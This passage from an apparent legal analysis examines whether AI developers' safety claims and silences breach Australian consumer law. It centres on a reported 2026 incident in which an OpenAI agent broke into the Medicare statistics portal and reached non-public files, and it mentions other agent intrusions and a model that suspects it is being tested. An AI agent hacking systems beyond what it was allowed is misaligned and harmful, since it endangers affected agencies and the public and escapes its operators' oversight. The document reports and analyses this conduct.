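The last example is about something OpenAI did not say. In June 2026, one of its AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in Parliament in November.

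| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its AI system hacked Hugging Face, in a separate incident |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare incident |
| 26 August | News coverage appears of OpenAI's official report on the Hugging Face attack |
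| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
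| 28 September | OpenAI apologises in a blog post |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gives evidence to a parliamentary committee |

Some reports give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in the United States when the agent got in. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find and record the incident, and another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for nearly 36 hours.

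The email itself was fairly frank. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of the server's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing.

Kwon apologised when he appeared before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney. Stan's *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (2026) reports that a separate Senate inquiry, led by the Greens, had asked Sam Altman to testify. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) records Kwon's main admissions. He said OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, but had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Services Australia might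 never have discovered the break-in without the email. OpenAI's agents had also reached data in at least four other federal and state government websites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations around the world about similar incidents.

Parliamentary privilege would prevent a claimant from relying on these admissions in court, so the ACCC would have to prove the same facts in another way. It could use OpenAI's blog post of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which the company said it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, read the post as an admission that OpenAI should have done more to notify the government promptly. The ACCC could also get the original emails from Services Australia, even though copies were sent to Parliament.

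Even if the delay were proved, the harder part of the case would remain. Section 18 does not fit well with either the silence towards Services Australia or the separate silence towards everybody else.

OpenAI had little excuse for failing to warn Services Australia about the break-in. A short private warning would have let the agency fix the security hole four weeks earlier. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". But OpenAI was not selling anything to the agency at the time. Under the High Court's narrow reading of "trade or commerce", the failure looks like the mishandling of an accident, and a court would probably find that it was not commercial.

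The second silence is more closely connected to OpenAI's business, because customers and potential customers were following the story of its escaped agents. OpenAI also delayed deliberately, so it could not argue that it had overlooked the matter. But it had a good reason not to announce the break-in before the agency repaired the portal, since criminals could have used the same flaw. Customers could reasonably expect to hear about the incident eventually, but perhaps not in August.

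A claimant would therefore do better to look for a public statement by OpenAI that the silence made misleading. Three statements are worth examining.

The earliest claim is from 21 July. ABC7 New York's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face an "unprecedented cyber incident". Another of OpenAI's agents had broken into the Medicare portal a month before. OpenAI did not know that yet, but a company can breach section 18 without knowing that its claim is misleading. OpenAI could answer that "unprecedented" referred to the scale of the attack, which seems the more natural reading and which a court would probably accept.

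On 26 August, two weeks after OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. A report on the causes of one attack does not have to list every other incident, but it could mislead if it gave readers the impression that OpenAI had searched its records and found nothing else. A claimant would need to point to the words that gave that impression.

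The most promising claim to challenge is one described in California's lawsuit, which says OpenAI gave an assurance that it constantly oversaw its experiments. In June, an agent broke into a foreign government's website, and OpenAI found out only by reviewing billions of past test and training runs. If Australian customers had received that assurance, the incident would be strong evidence that it was false. The delay in telling Services Australia would then matter mainly because it meant customers took longer to learn the truth.

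The delay alone probably did not breach section 18. The result would be different if OpenAI had said something untrue to a customer in the meantime. Suppose a hospital was deciding in early September whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its records, and asked whether there had been any incidents besides Hugging Face. If a salesperson answered "none that we know of", that would be a plainly false statement made while selling a product. No such conversation is public.

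Other laws may apply better to the break-in. The government has been considering whether the break-in breached Australian law, and whether to make AI companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a reporting rule.

OpenAI's apology may also make it riskier for the company to stay silent about a future breach. According to Pearlman, Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately and update them regularly. He also said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The more often OpenAI repeats such promises to customers outside Parliament, the more reasonable it becomes for them to take its silence to mean that no breach has occurred.

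### All the kinds of claim compared

The clearest case of a safety commitment is still OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power. In October, Kwon said that the share of OpenAI's total computing power used to improve alignment had grown substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". This may not conflict with the 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" that Altman wrote about in 2024, even though it sounds lower, because alignment is only one part of safety work.

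Florida quotes OpenAI's mission statement that safety is "core to our mission". The full sentence defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This makes the claim even harder to test, since almost anything a developer does to improve its product would qualify. Florida points out that OpenAI closed its superalignment team, but a company can close a team and still regard safety as central. An Australian court would probably treat the sentence as too general to mislead anyone about a particular fact.

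| Kind of claim | Example | Strongest objection | Best defence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product marketing | OpenAI: "helps keep teens safe by default" | The stronger protections may not reach teenagers whose age OpenAI does not know | "Helps" is not a guarantee, and some protections apply to everyone | Misleading if many teenagers lacked the stronger protections |
| Figure from tests | OpenAI: 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory replies | It counts small and severe failures together | OpenAI named its standard and published more detail the same day | Probably lawful in the original post, but risky in an advertisement |
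| Comparison | Google: "our most secure model family to date" | The evidence may not cover every kind of attack or every model in the family | Google ran the same attacks on old and new models | Probably lawful in the original post |
| Overall risk rating | Anthropic: "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model often suspects that it is in a test | It is an honest opinion with the main caveat beside it | Probably lawful where readers see the caveat |
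| Commitment | OpenAI: 20% of its computing power | There is no public sign of a budget or schedule | The pledge covered only what OpenAI had in July 2023 and runs until 2027 | Uncertain without OpenAI's internal records |
| Mission statement | OpenAI: safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI closed its superalignment team | The statement is too general to convey a particular fact | Probably lawful |
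| Silence | OpenAI: the delay over the Medicare portal | OpenAI knew for 29 days before it told the agency | The delay was not commercial, and publicity could have helped criminals | Probably lawful, unless OpenAI also told customers something untrue |

The likely results depend heavily on where a claim appeared. Three of the claims likely to pass would do so because their first readers could see what the company had measured. Each would be more likely to fail if it appeared on an app page.

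### Drafting a claim that would survive

A developer can lower the risk a good deal by putting six things into the claim or right beside it:

- **The version.** Name the model and its settings. A result for the paid version of a chatbot may not hold for the free one.
- **The test.** Explain what the testers did and who they were. "Red-teamed" alone tells readers neither.
- **The result.** Give the number, and for an improvement give the starting point too. "From 23% to 9%" tells readers more than "61% fewer".
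- **The limits.** Name the most important thing that nobody tested or that still goes wrong. Put it where people read the claim, not in a linked document.
- **The date.** Readers need to know whether the test came before or after the latest update.
- **The correction.** Choose somebody to check the claim after each update and each serious incident. That person needs the power to change it everywhere it appears, including in sales presentations.

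Google's claim could satisfy this list with very little new work. A version for business customers might read: "In our tests up to May 2025, one automated attack using hidden instructions in emails succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0. Other attacks gave different results." Google would also have to say which model in the family it tested.

OpenAI's post about teenagers would need more rewriting. If the protections depended on age, an accurate version might be: "When we know a user is under 18, ChatGPT turns on extra protections. They don't catch everything, and they may not work if your child has given an adult's date of birth." A marketing team would much prefer "safe by default", but this version gives parents a reason to check the date of birth on their child's account.
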